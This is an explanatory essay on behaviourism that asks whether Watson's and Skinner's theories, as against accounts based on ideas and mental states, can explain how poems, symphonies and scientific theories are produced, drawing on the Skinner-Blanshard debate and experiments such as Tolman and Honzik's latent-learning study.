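# Behaviourism and mental-state accounts of composition and scientific discovery

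## What behaviourism claims and what it is asked to explain

Behaviourism is a family of doctrines in psychology and philosophy that explain what people and animals do by their surroundings and their past, and give thoughts and feelings no independent role. The American psychologist John B. Watson named it in a 1913 manifesto that urged psychologists to study behaviour rather than consciousness. The approach was very popular from about the 1920s until the middle decades of the century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*. Cognitive science, which explains behaviour by information processing in the head, replaced it from around 1960.

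Critics of behaviourism have long objected that it cannot explain composition and scientific discovery. They accept that rats learn to press levers for food, but deny that anyone wrote a symphony or worked out a theory of gravitation that way. Behaviourists worked with two different kinds of learning, and an argument can refute one without affecting the other, so judging the objection requires knowing which kinds it covers.

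### The reflex theory and its decline

A reflex is a response that a stimulus elicits. Some reflexes are inborn, such as closing the eyelid when something flies towards the eye or narrowing the pupil in bright light. An animal acquires others when a neutral stimulus is repeatedly paired with one that already elicits the response. Pavlov (1927) called these acquired responses conditioned reflexes. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, he described a dog whose salivary duct he had rerouted to the outside of its cheek so that he could count the drops. A metronome had become a signal for food. When it began to beat, the dog started to salivate after 9 seconds and produced eleven drops within 45 seconds. Salivation at the sight of bread is also acquired, although it seems inborn. Pavlov's colleague Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone and found that they did not salivate at bread or meat until they had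 eaten those foods several times.

The idea appealed to scientists because it was simple and seemed rigorous. Pavlov considered the reflex a properly scientific notion because it "implies necessity". A stimulus excites a nerve, the impulse travels to the brain or spinal cord and out again to a muscle or gland, and the response follows as effect follows cause. Reflexes could also form chains. When a bird builds a nest, on this account, the result of each act is the stimulus for the next. The Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov had gone further in 1863 and treated thoughts as reflexes whose final movement the brain holds back. Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, traces this appeal to the example of mechanics, which had succeeded by breaking complicated motions into simple components. By 1929 the psychologists Hull and Baernstein reported a growing belief that the conditioned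 reflex was the basic mechanism of all mental life, which would make a finished score the result of a very long chain of reflexes.

Physiologists had trouble explaining even walking as a series of reflexes. Charles Sherrington, the leading authority on reflexes, believed it was one. According to *The flexion synergy, mother of all synergies and father of new models*, he thought that a reflex bends the leg and that the leg then straightens as a rebound. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, describe an experiment that provided evidence against this view. Thomas Graham Brown carried it out in Sherrington's own laboratory and published it in 1911. He cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from a cat's hind legs, so that their movements could send no signal back. He then triggered stepping by cutting the spinal cord at a distance from the centre that controls the legs.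 If each step supplied the stimulus for the next, the rhythm should have failed, but it hardly changed. Graham Brown concluded that the rhythm arises inside the spinal cord and that sensation adjusts it to the ground underfoot.

His contemporaries largely ignored him. Opinion changed only after 1961, when Donald Wilson removed all sensory input from locusts' wings and found that they still beat in a coordinated rhythm, though more slowly than usual, with only wind on the head to keep them going. Wilson had set out to show the opposite. According to Calabrese and Marder, the change was complete by 1983.

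Chirimuuta lists several other objections that critics raised in the early decades of the century. The supposedly elementary reflexes were unstable; for example, the patch of skin where stimulation made a dog scratch moved from day to day. When an expected reflex failed to appear, the theory's defenders invoked "inhibition" without independent evidence of it. Much of the data also came from animals that experimenters had operated on or isolated from all ordinary stimuli. Chirimuuta does not claim to know how much these criticisms contributed to the theory's decline. Computation, which offered neuroscientists a different way to simplify the brain, eventually eclipsed it.

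### Behaviour and its consequences

None of this does much to weaken the position of B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist of the following generation, because the learning that interested him does not begin with a stimulus that forces a response. His approach grew out of the work of Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in boxes with food visible outside and recorded how long they took to escape. Their times improved gradually over repeated trials. Thorndike inferred the law of effect: responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and those followed by discomfort become less so.

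Skinner used the term "operant" for behaviour that an animal produces now and then without any stimulus compelling it, and that becomes more or less likely through its consequences. A consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely in similar circumstances is a reinforcement. If food arrives when a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, the rat will press more often when the light is on again. Skinner's everyday example, which his critic Blanshard quotes against him in *The Problem of Consciousness* (1967), is a restaurant. A good meal brings us back, and a bad one may end our visits. We go in because of how earlier visits turned out, not because the sight of the restaurant compels us to in the way that the taste of food makes us salivate.

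A trainer who reinforces closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour can build up long sequences that the animal would never have produced all at once. This is called shaping, and Skinner thought that it produced human speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* explains that he also compared the process with natural selection. Wings look designed for flight, but variation and selection produced them. Similarly, behaviour looks as though it aims at a goal, but past consequences selected it from the various things the animal happened to do. This comparison makes the operant a much more serious candidate than the reflex for explaining a poem or a theory. Where the difference between operants and reflexes does not matter, "learned response" will refer to both.

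### A method, a theory of causes and a theory of meaning

"Behaviourism" names at least three positions, and the complaint about symphonies bears on them unequally.

Methodological behaviourism holds that psychologists should study behaviour, which anyone can observe, and leave private mental states out of the science. Taken strictly, this rule leaves open whether composers have ideas. Blanshard thought behaviourists could not remain neutral on the question for long, because if conscious events exist and differ from bodily ones, a method that disregards them cannot give an adequate account of the mind.

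Radical behaviourism, Skinner's position, is a claim about the causes of behaviour. Skinner accepted that people have private thoughts, but he considered a thought to be behaviour that takes place inside the skin, and he held that inner states are "not relevant in a functional analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. He had two arguments for this. First, saying that a man reaches for an object because he sees it as a wallet explains one thing he does by another, which still needs explaining. Second, if the environment determines what happens in the nervous system, and the nervous system determines what the body does, then a law must connect the environment directly with the behaviour, and knowledge of the middle link cannot change that law.

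According to Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, behaviourism also assumes that organisms have no innate principles to guide their learning and that they use one general-purpose learning process for every kind of problem. The same process must therefore explain both how a rat learns about levers and how a person learns counterpoint.

Not every behaviourist psychologist went this far. Edward Tolman, who considered himself a behaviourist, concluded that rats form something like a map of their surroundings and that the map determines which way they turn.

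Philosophical behaviourism is a theory of what mental words mean. To believe that you have a dental appointment at two is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, such as turning up at two. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher most closely associated with the position, compared explaining behaviour this way to saying that a glass broke because it was brittle. A stone broke the glass, and "brittle" describes what sort of glass it was. Ryle could therefore agree that Newton had ideas about gravitation, and mean that Newton was able and apt to do many things, including calculate orbits. He would deny that the ideas were hidden events that caused the calculations. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers the most telling objection to the view to be that it stops mental states from causing behaviour. We ordinarily suppose that a man's jealousy causes his jealous behaviour,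 but if the jealousy simply is the tendency to behave that way, it cannot, because nothing causes itself.

### What the critics would put in its place

The critics agree that inner states do some of the work. They disagree about what those states are.

Blanshard, an American philosopher who debated with Skinner in print, took mental states to be conscious ideas, which he thought could not be reduced to any physical change. He argued that if Skinner were right, Newton's ideas of gravitation never affected what Newton wrote, which Blanshard found unbelievable. Most cognitive scientists instead appeal to representations, which are inner states that stand for something and guide behaviour towards it, whether or not the person is aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how a representation comes between past experience and behaviour. A history of enjoying ice cream will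 not make someone reach for a dish of it unless he sees it as ice cream.

Blanshard's account requires conscious experience and the cognitive scientist's does not, though the two are easily taken to agree. The processes that cognitive scientists posit are as open to public investigation as those Pavlov studied, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of consciousness now accuse cognitive science of neglecting experience, as others accused the behaviourists. A machine might have representations that guide what it writes but no experience. It would then be a composer with ideas on the cognitive scientist's account but only an empty mechanism on Blanshard's.

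Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about Mars, for example, while a kidney is not about anything. The word has only a distant connection with doing things intentionally. Behaviourist analyses can also allow for intentionality. The philosopher U. T. Place thought that beliefs could be analysed as dispositions to behave, though sensations such as pain could not. Understanding is a grasp of how the things in some domain depend on one another, which a person shows by using it correctly in new cases. Someone who understands gravitation can say what would happen to an orbit if the planet were closer to the sun. Whether understanding also requires consciousness is disputed. Blanshard thought it did, and described the understanding that philosophers prize as an experience of insight.

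### What counts as an achievement

An achievement here means a new and valuable work or result that its maker did not simply copy or learn from someone else. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Nanay, in *An experiential account of creativity*, illustrates the difference with Bill and Jane, who have the same idea independently, Bill on Monday and Jane a day later. Only Bill's is new to history, yet Jane's mind may have worked exactly as his did. The examples in the complaint against behaviourism are all new to history, but explaining how a work came about requires only that it was new to its maker, since a predecessor the maker didn't know about had no effect on how the maker produced it.

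Nanay also distinguishes originality, which belongs to products, from creativity, which belongs to mental processes. An original product is one that does not derive from somebody else's, and the opposite of a creative process is a mechanical one. Either can occur without the other. A schoolchild who finds an ingenious route to the answer of a set problem has thought creatively, but the answer is the same as everybody else's in the class. Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanisation may be an example of the reverse. By the usual story, he dropped one substance after another into liquid rubber until he came to sulphur. Nanay says the process was mechanical if he was working his way along a shelf, but creative if he had run out of candidates and sulphur then occurred to him as something he had not thought possible. The surviving story does not settle which happened. A critic of behaviourism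 therefore cannot infer the kind of thinking that produced a theory directly from the theory's originality.

### The objection in premises

Set out step by step, the objection runs as follows.

1. People compose symphonies and poems, and discover proofs and theories.
2. To explain this, behaviourism can offer only present stimuli, the consequences of past behaviour, and dispositions to behave.
3. These do not suffice.
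4. Mental states such as ideas, intentions and understanding, added to the rest, do suffice.
5. So an explanation of these achievements has to bring in mental states.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is fair to Skinner and Ryle taken together, but less fair to Tolman, who posited cognitive maps. Nearly all the argument is over the third, for which critics give four reasons. One is that ideas are plainly among the causes of what people write, as Blanshard's remark about Newton supposes. Another is that human work is new and has structure over long stretches; the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that children of four or five already produce and understand sentences they have never heard. A third is that a search that tries things blindly and keeps what works would seem to need far longer than any composer has. The last is that people can think without moving. A person who is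 completely paralysed can presumably still think, and a mathematician can finish a proof before moving a finger. The objection about search time applies to learning by consequences, whereas silent thought is mainly a difficulty for philosophical behaviourists, who have to say what the disposition is when the behaviour never occurs.

If one of these reasons succeeds, it secures the third premise but gives no support to the fourth. Graham Brown's experiment on cats, for example, was strong evidence against chains of reflexes, but they were replaced by a circuit in the spinal cord, to which nobody attributes ideas. Stimuli and rewards might likewise fail to explain composition, and the missing part could be some organisation of the brain that is neither conscious nor a representation of anything. Some writers on creativity, Nanay reports, have denied that it has any psychological explanation,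 and Plato attributed it to the gods. The conclusion therefore needs positive evidence that mental states explain composition and discovery, and do so better than the alternatives. Anyone defending it must also answer Skinner's question. A critic who says that Newton wrote what he did because he had the idea of gravitation still has to explain how he got the idea, and if that explanation appealed only to his training and surroundings, Skinner would have claimed it as his own.

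## How Watson and Skinner explain a poem or a theory

Behaviourists tried to explain new poems and theories by training and environment alone. Watson explained them as trial and error with words, most of them silent. Skinner thought little of earlier behaviourist accounts of language, including Watson's, and worked for more than twenty years on a replacement meant to cover sonnets, algebra and the prediction of unseen planets.

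### Trial and error in words

Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, denied that he had ever quite held the view in the title, and blamed the misunderstanding on his loose writing for elementary students. He said that a person thinks with his whole body, and that deaf people think partly with their hands. But he held that most people think mainly through speech, because from the age of three or four they make perhaps a thousand adjustments in words for every one they make by hand. He therefore used "thinking" to mean all silent verbal activity, along with the shrugs and raised eyebrows that can replace words.

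Watson graded this activity by how much of it is new. Someone who recites a nursery rhyme, or "two and two equal four", only repeats an old habit. Someone who tries to recover a half-forgotten stanza, or tests one formula after another on a mathematical problem, already has all the parts but must search for the right one. Composition and discovery belong to the highest grade, where the problem is new. His example was a man who suddenly loses his job and his money, has only hours to choose a new line of work, and must work out the choice in words before he can act.

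Watson considered thinking of this kind to be exactly like a rat's first run through a complicated maze. The rat enters blind alleys and turns back until it reaches the food, and then its hunger stops driving it and it goes to sleep. The thinker tries one line of words after another until he reaches a conclusion that removes whatever was driving him. The solution recombines pieces of old habits, none of which solves the problem alone. In his later book *Behaviorism*, Watson applied the idea to literature, saying that a writer arrives at a new poem by moving words about until a new pattern turns up.

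Watson's best evidence came from people who thought aloud. A visiting colleague had noticed an odd object in the passage outside the shower, a shallow nickel pan about twelve inches by twenty, with a half-circle bent into one end and a ball-and-socket joint holding it on an adjustable stand. Watson asked him to work out its purpose aloud. The colleague said it looked a little like an invalid's table but would never hold a tray of dishes. He thought it might be a failed invention, but the landlord was a bank porter who looked like a prize-fighter. He got no further that day. On the second night the two men discussed how the landlord could live so well on a porter's pay, and Watson mentioned that the man's wife was a hairdresser. The next morning the colleague began again. He said the pan might be for washing or weighing a baby, but the couple had no baby. Then he reasoned that the curve would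 fit a person's neck and the wife was a hairdresser, so the hair must spread out over the pan. He smiled, sighed and turned to something else, which Watson took as the equivalent of finding food.

The colleague's reasoning does include false starts and returns, as Watson said. But a rat has to walk down a blind alley to find out that it is blind, whereas the colleague dropped his guess that the pan was for a baby without testing it, because he knew there was no baby in the house. One of his remarks gave him a reason to abandon another, and nothing in the rat's behaviour obviously corresponds to that. Watson says only that people stop one line of words and begin another "for exactly the same reasons" as in manual learning. The decisive hint fits his account well, though, because it came from outside and changed what the colleague went on to say.

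Two other contributors to the same symposium pressed Watson on general terms, which a theory also needs. They argued that a man who takes a bridle path round a hill is responding to steepness, a quality that this hill shares with others. Watson replied that the man learned the word as a boy, when he panted up a slope and his mother called it steep. On later walks he found that hard work followed the word and that turning aside avoided the work. Now the hill prompts the word, which prompts the detour. This is a reasonable account of "steep". Watson claimed that "justice" and "infinity" have the same kind of history, but he did not trace it.

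### Does thinking need muscles?

Most thinking is silent, so Watson had to infer that it goes on in the same way as thinking aloud. Similarly, if a friend fumbles for two minutes with a cigarette case that has a hidden spring, takes it into an empty room and comes out half an hour later with it open, we assume that he went on fumbling. Children think aloud at first, and in *The Unconscious of the Behaviorist* Watson held that they go quiet because their talk disturbs other people and adults subdue it.

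Watson's colleague Karl Lashley had unpublished recordings of tongue movements that seemed to support him. When a subject whispered a sentence and then silently thought it, the two tracings matched except in size. But the match disappeared if the subject did other work in between. Watson answered that many different muscular combinations can produce the same word. That may be true, but it means a mismatch could never count against his theory.

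Smith and colleagues published a more direct test in 1947. Curare paralyses the voluntary muscles by blocking nerve signals to them. Smith, an anaesthetist, took enough to paralyse him completely while others kept him breathing artificially. If thinking consists of small movements of the speech muscles, he should have stopped thinking. Afterwards he reported that his mind had been clear throughout and that he remembered what had happened around him.

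The only subject was one of the investigators, and he gave his account after the event. Watson distrusted such accounts, and liked to point out that golfers swear they keep their eyes on the ball when film shows that they don't. But other people who were in the room can check his memory of what happened there, which makes this report better than most. Following events is also less demanding than solving a new problem, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about the kind of thinking Watson ranked highest. The more serious limitation is that curare acts where nerve meets muscle, so the brain can keep sending signals to the tongue when the tongue can't respond. A defender of Watson could say that thinking consists of those signals, or of changes in glands and other organs that curare largely spares. But he would then give up the claim that made the theory attractive, that a sensitive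 enough instrument on the throat would show when a person was thinking.

### Words with many causes

Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) did not require thought to involve muscle movement. It identified thought with behaviour that could be silent and need not involve words. Skinner had noticed that with a little practice one can think the words "bubble, bubble" while holding the mouth wide open. He doubted that silent speech always uses the muscles of ordinary speech, but left open what it does use. His account is therefore not refuted if people can still think when curare has paralysed their muscles. However, behaviour that may move no muscle, and that only the person doing it can notice, is hard to distinguish from what everyone else calls a thought. Skinner answered that such behaviour has no special powers and follows the same laws as talking aloud.

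Skinner began with the idea that every word a person knows has some probability of being said at a given moment, and that many conditions can raise that probability together. A person who hears "president", "Virginia", "false teeth" and "cherry tree" will probably say "George Washington", though none of these hints alone would be likely to produce the name. Behaviourists call this multiple control. A later essay in the extended edition of *Verbal Behavior* gives a subtler example. A visitor is rummaging in his briefcase for a letter in an office with a large sailfish on the wall. The sailfish makes him more likely to say that he is "fishing" for the letter, even though he isn't talking about the fish. If the wall displayed guns, he might say "hunting" instead.

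Responses can also break into pieces and recombine. Skinner analysed a passage about a river that contains the phrase "as though her heart was brook". The expected word is "broken", but the subject of rivers has strengthened "brook", and the two have merged. On this view, two influences acted on the writer at once and produced the pun, so he did not need to think of it first and then carry it out.

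Skinner conceded that this supplies only raw material. The strengths of separate words do not explain the larger design of most speech and writing, and he asked, "But who is the manufacturer?" He proposed that some of a person's verbal behaviour is a response to the rest of it, and he called such responses autoclitics. They depend on other words that the speaker is producing or about to produce, and they alter the effect of those words on the listener. He rejected the alternative of a speaker inside the speaker, because we would then have to explain how the inner one behaves. "I think" indicates that what follows is weak. "Is" turns "man" and "hungry" into an assertion. Word order, grammatical endings and punctuation have similar effects. Four basic responses, "Sam", "rent", "boat" and "leak", can become "Sam rented a boat. The boat leaked", or "He rented a boat, but it leaked", or "He rented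 a leaky boat", depending on what the speaker adds.

Many sentences are stock patterns with a word or two changed. Skinner reserved the term "composition" for cases so unusual or complex that no stock pattern fits and the speaker has to arrange his responses in a new way. In his review of *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky denied that these processes could produce the sentences people say.

The most ambitious application is Skinner's analysis of Shakespeare's sonnet on lust, which begins "Th'expense of spirit in a waste of shame". Skinner sorted its vocabulary into groups. Words of waste and blame, treachery, violence (such as "murderous" and "bloody") and excess belong to hell, while "bliss" and "joy" belong to heaven. Pairs such as "had" and "having" mark the passage of time. In his account, each word strengthens its neighbours, and the writer's experience of earlier sonnets strengthens a certain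 metre and rhyme. Skinner described the reconstruction as "rather speculative". He also listed other first lines that the same material allows, among them "A waste of spirit in the expense of shame", and said that the metre heavily influenced the final choice. But that alternative scans equally well with the same elision that the original needs, so the groups of words and the metre explain why some such line was likely but not why Shakespeare wrote this one.

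### The writer as audience and editor

Perhaps Shakespeare tried both lines and preferred the one we have. Skinner's account allows for this, because he held that a speaker is also his own listener, and an unusually good one, since he knows the same language and has had the same experiences. A musician composes what he finds reinforcing to hear, and a poet writes what he finds reinforcing to read. This gives Watson's search the stopping point it needed, because the poet stops when the line sounds right to him, just as the rat stops when it reaches the food.

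The introduction to the extended edition of *Verbal Behavior* offers an analogy. Most people who have never touched a harp could eventually pick out the opening of "Yankee Doodle" by plucking strings and hearing whether they were getting closer, because they already know the tune. The composer of a new symphony has no finished tune to compare his attempts with. He has heard a lot of other music, which makes some continuations sound better to him than others, and in Skinner's account all his guidance has to come from that.

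Writers also discard material, which Skinner explained by punishment. Other people ridicule, correct or ignore some of what we say. Afterwards, starting to make a similar remark is unpleasant, and we get relief by stopping or saying something else. He supported this with an experiment in which a hungry pigeon got food for pecking whichever of four printed words named the colour in front of it. If it pecked without looking, it still got food about one time in four, and it learned slowly if at all. When each wrong peck turned the apparatus off for a few minutes, the pigeon began to hesitate, then to look at the colour first, and its accuracy improved greatly.

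A penalty can make an animal check before it acts, but poets do something harder when they correct a line as they write it. M. R. Ridley examined Keats's manuscripts and concluded that Keats made most of his corrections while composing and abandoned words before he had finished writing them. Skinner admitted that silently rehearsing the line could not reasonably explain such quick changes. He suggested that something in producing a word lets the writer reject it before it is complete, and he granted that this was a difficult subject because nobody else can observe it. A cognitive scientist might say that Keats compared the word with what he wanted the line to do. Skinner also places an unobserved inner event at that point, but he classes it as a stimulus.

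### How a scientist constructs a new statement

A poet can write to please himself, but other people act on what a scientist says, so scientific communities reward exact description and discourage wit, exaggeration and most metaphor. A metaphor may still start a theory. Skinner thought that the molecular theory of gases probably began when someone described the pressure on the wall of a container in words normally used for pebbles hitting a wall. Other evidence later supported the same words, until they were hardly metaphorical.

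Scientists also construct statements that nothing in front of them prompts. Someone who counts the men in a dozen rooms and says "four" at the end has not seen four men together. In algebra, a mathematician replaces one term with a permitted equivalent, as he might swap slips of paper, and may arrive at a useful sentence that nobody has uttered before. Skinner cited an experiment by Moore and Anderson, who trained beginners to solve problems in propositional logic. Each subject received premises, a set of rules and a conclusion to reach. At each step he named a rule, and the experimenters supplied the result of applying it. The subjects became skilful although they did not know what their operations meant.

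Skinner applied this account even to the discovery of a planet. In his example, an astronomer works on statements about the orbits of known planets until he derives the size and position of one that no one has seen. He then points a telescope and makes much the same statement because he sees the planet. The statement now has two independent sources of strength, and for Skinner that is what confirmation is. When nobody can observe the events, as with evolution in the remote past, confirmation has to come from constructing the statement in several separate ways.

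This is the most convincing part of his account. It explains how a person can reach a true statement about something he has never encountered, without supposing that he had the idea beforehand. But rules only determine which moves are allowed, and most steps allow a great many. Moore and Anderson gave their subjects the rules and the result to reach, and practice on similar problems taught them which moves to choose. Someone devising a theory may have neither. Skinner held that hypotheses often start as loose extensions of a familiar description, like the pebbles, or as weak verbal associations. That explains why a scientist has something to test, but hardly explains how he finds a good hypothesis among all the bad ones that resemblance and association could supply.

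### The poet and the mother

In October 1971 Skinner told an audience at the Poetry Center in New York that a poet has a poem much as a woman has a baby. A mother supplies half the genes, which she got from her own parents, along with protection, warmth and nourishment, but she does not design her child's eye colour or talents. She is the place where a biological process happens. Skinner argued that a poet is also a place, where a genetic inheritance and a personal history come together and produce something new, as variation and selection produced new species in Darwin's theory. Because the poet cannot know all of that history, he credits a muse or an unconscious mind. When Skinner had explained this view to a well-known poet some years earlier, the poet replied, "That leaves no place for me as a poet." Skinner thought it offered poets something better than flattery, because people who understand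 the conditions that lead to poems can arrange for more and better ones.

Skinner himself noticed that a poet, unlike a mother with her unborn baby, can revise a poem by rejecting some pieces and putting others together. He answered that the poet had to learn how to do this, so composing the pieces is no more an act of creation than having them. This answer traces the skill to the past, but the poet still exercises it in the present, and which pieces he keeps depends on the condition his past has left him in. The comparison with pregnancy supports the same point, since a biologist who knew everything about the parents' genes would still have to study what goes on in the womb.

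In the lecture, Skinner also read out a poem of his own, a verse reply to the critic I. A. Richards. He knew how he had come to write it, so he had a chance to improve on his treatment of Shakespeare. Instead, he gave a parody of a graduate student's commentary, explaining which philosophies the lines attack. The commentary notes what the poem takes from Richards's verses but does not otherwise try to trace the words to their causes.

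### Whitehead's black scorpion

*Verbal Behavior* grew out of a conversation at a Harvard dinner in 1934, where Skinner sat next to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead and argued enthusiastically for behaviourism. Whitehead allowed that science might account for all human behaviour except language. He then challenged Skinner to explain why Whitehead was sitting there saying, "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." Skinner outlined the book the next morning and answered the challenge in its epilogue.

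He first declined to explain that particular utterance, because people had forgotten most of the circumstances. He said that if someone had recorded a sudden drop in the room's temperature that evening, a physicist could not now explain it either, and could only suggest that somebody might have left a door ajar.

Skinner did know that there was no scorpion and that Whitehead spoke to make a point, for which an autumn leaf or a snowflake would have served as well. When the situation barely favours one word over another, slight influences can determine the choice. Skinner guessed that the influence was the topic of conversation, and that the black scorpion was behaviourism. On this account, the doctrine prompted the phrase as a metaphor, and the phrase prompted the autoclitic "No", which cancelled it. Whitehead was a generous man, and he may have been reassuring himself that nothing so dreadful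 had landed on the table. Skinner called this "a most improbable guess", but offered it to show that a lawful explanation was possible.

We can't predict anything from Skinner's guess. If Whitehead had said that no snowflake was falling, one could just as easily have made up a story about the coldness of behaviourism. The comparison with physics is also not quite fair. The physicist's suggestion about the door rests on laws of heat that others have measured, and with a log of the doors and windows he could calculate roughly how far the temperature should have fallen. Skinner had no laws that would let him predict from a log of Whitehead's week that he would mention a scorpion.

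Skinner said openly that he had not been greatly concerned with experimental proof. The second foreword to the reprint of *Verbal Behavior*, written by an admirer, agrees that the book contains "hardly any experimental evidence" for its propositions, but maintains that Skinner stated them in a form others can test. That is true of some of them. For example, an experimenter could randomly send visitors into an office with a sailfish or one with guns and count how often they said "fishing" or "hunting". Finding no difference would count against Skinner's proposition.

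A positive result would show that surroundings influence the choice of words, which someone who believes in intentions can accept. He can say that Whitehead wanted an example that nothing in the room would prompt. This explains why Whitehead named something absent and unlikely, and leaves the choice of a scorpion to the kind of associations Skinner describes. Skinner's remark that Whitehead spoke "to make a point" sounds like a report of such an intention. To explain the remark without intention, Skinner would have had to say what in Whitehead's history had taught him to argue that way.

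## Whether ideas cause what a composer or scientist writes

Most people would say that Newton's ideas about gravitation caused him to write what he did about it. If they are right, an explanation that leaves out his ideas leaves out a cause. Blanshard put this to Skinner in a debate published in 1967. Skinner replied that Newton's ideas did not cause his writings at all. This was a bolder claim than his separate complaint that crediting a work to a creative mind explains nothing.

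### The debate about Newton

Blanshard argued that if mental states have no effect on behaviour, then interest in the problem did not keep Newton at his desk, and his ideas of gravitation made no difference to what he put on paper. It would also follow that jealousy did not move Othello, and that nobody ever did anything because he saw that it was his duty. Blanshard admitted that contradicting nearly every novelist and historian doesn't prove a theory wrong, but he thought it put the burden of proof on the behaviourist.

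Skinner accepted these consequences and asked why they were absurd. Other people infer Newton's ideas from what he said and wrote. Newton knew somewhat more, because he also noticed what he almost said and what he wrote and then took back. Skinner counted all of these as responses, some of them silent. He held that the silent responses did not cause the ones that reached the page, and that Newton's history caused both. In reply to general opinion, Skinner remarked that moralists and historians would also have called it nonsense when physicists first said how much energy a lump of mud contains.

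Skinner used Othello as an illustration. When Othello stabs himself, the wound causes both his pain and his death, and the pain doesn't kill him. Skinner argued that, in the same way, Iago's scheming produced both Othello's jealous feelings and his jealous acts, and the feelings did not produce the acts.

Blanshard answered with an analogy to a car. Every chug of the engine has earlier causes, and these are remoter causes of the car's moving, but nobody concludes that the car can move without its engine. Likewise, a psychologist may find a law that connects the first event in a chain with the third without mentioning the second, but the second still occurs and causes the third.

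Blanshard's engine shows that a link in a causal chain remains a cause when a theorist ignores it. This is a good answer to Skinner's older argument that a law can relate behaviour directly to the environment, because the inner state is still a cause in that argument. But Skinner also held, in the argument about Othello, that the inner state isn't a cause. Begelman (2013), in *I: B. F. Skinner on Private Events*, quotes him as saying that a private event is "at best no more than a link in a causal chain" and usually not even that. Blanshard's example doesn't show that Newton's ideas were a link. Skinner could say they were more like the engine's noise, which regularly accompanies the car's motion but doesn't drive the wheels.

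### Telling the two structures apart

The two positions correspond to two arrangements of causes:

- **Intermediate link:** history → idea → writing
- **Common cause:** idea ← history → writing

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to tell the arrangements apart. Suppose a hundred astronomy students receive training A and another hundred receive training B. Eighty of the first group and twenty of the second form the idea that the sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance.

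Suppose first that training affects what a student writes only through the idea. Whichever training he had, a student with the idea writes down the law nine times in ten, and a student without it does so one time in ten. In the first group, 72 of the 80 students with the idea and 2 of the 20 without it will write down the law, for a total of 74. In the second group, 18 of the 20 with the idea and 8 of the 80 without it will do so, for a total of 26.

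Suppose instead that the training is a common cause of having the idea and writing the law. Training A leads 74 students in a hundred to write the law and training B leads 26, regardless of whether they have the idea. The totals are the same as before. About 64 per cent of students with the idea will still write the law, compared with 36 per cent of those without it, because most students with the idea had training A. So finding that people with an idea tend to write accordingly doesn't show that the idea had any effect.

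Comparing students who had the same training but differ in whether they have the idea is fair only if their histories match in every respect that matters. But if Skinner is right that history determines ideas, students whose histories matched that closely would never differ in their ideas.

The intervention test avoids this difficulty. An experimenter changes the inner state, holds the history fixed, and checks whether the behaviour changes. In the example, the experimenter would somehow remove the idea from every student with training A, or supply it to every student with training B, and change nothing else about them.

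| Students out of 100 who write the law (invented numbers) | Intermediate link | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training A, left alone | 74 | 74 |
| Training B, left alone | 26 | 26 |
| Training A, idea removed | 10 | 74 |
| Training B, idea supplied | 90 | 26 |

A real case could combine the two arrangements, with history affecting the writing partly through the idea and partly in other ways. Removing the idea would then lower the first figure, but not all the way to 10.

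The top two rows matter for Skinner's practical argument. He told Blanshard that teachers had spent more than two thousand years trying to stimulate minds, with little to show for it. He thought they would do better to create surroundings in which pupils produce original statements. He also said that preventing war requires changing the environment rather than people's feelings. He may be right, but better training raises the number of students who write the law from 26 to 74 under either arrangement. The success of such a programme would show that history matters, which Blanshard did not deny.

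Blanshard's main positive evidence doesn't show that ideas cause writing either. He said that he was directly aware of thinking about behaviourism in order to criticise it, and that no argument against this awareness could be as certain as the awareness itself. Skinner doubted that people observe their inner lives well. A child learns colour words from adults who can see the same coloured things, but nobody can teach him the difference between guessing and believing that way, because the teacher can't see which he is doing. But even if Blanshard is right, and Newton knew for certain that he had the idea before he wrote it down, it doesn't follow that he knew the idea caused the writing. Othello can be just as certain that he is in pain before he dies, although his wound causes both the pain and the death.

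### Skinner's own account needs the link

Skinner's own account of composition gives a reason to reject the common-cause reply without relying on introspection. He holds that writers respond to their own words, including silent ones, whenever they reject a line or qualify a sentence. If silent responses never cause audible or written ones, most of *Verbal Behavior* is false.

Begelman also argues that if private events are behaviour, as Skinner insisted, it is hard to see why they should have no effects when public behaviour has many, including on the person who produces it.

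Later radical behaviourists were more moderate. Moore (1984), in *On privacy, causes, and contingencies*, allows that a private event can serve as a signal for further behaviour or as a reinforcement, but holds that its power to do so presumably comes from some earlier public event. On this view, Newton's silent formulation of a law could help produce the written one, and his education would explain why it had that effect. In *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It* (2013), Moore criticises the idea that the environment triggers a mental state in a separate, unobservable dimension, and that this state then triggers the response.

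That position is easier to defend than Skinner's answer to Blanshard, and anyone who takes it concedes the point about Newton. The remaining dispute is over what kind of inner event causes the writing. Moore would call it small-scale behaviour, while a cognitive scientist would call it a representation.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

Nobody can run the intervention test on Newton. We can change a living person's idea by arguing with him, but the argument then becomes part of his history. Researchers can now overwrite a language model's internal states without changing its training, but psychologists in Skinner's time had no comparable method. They could, however, change something else while holding fixed the consequences of the behaviour they were studying, which was the part of an animal's history that behaviourists relied on most.

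Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an early experiment of this sort in 1930. Once a day, they ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen T-shaped sections. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary, reports that on the twelfth day the third group did as well as the group that had always found food. According to Ormrod (2008), the third group went on to do better than that group.

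The first meal came at the end of the eleventh run, so the twelfth run was the first it could have affected. If reward works by gradually strengthening correct turns, as Thorndike's law of effect implies, the rats should have needed many more meals to catch up. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout of the maze and did not use what they knew until there was something to gain. Psychologists call this latent learning.

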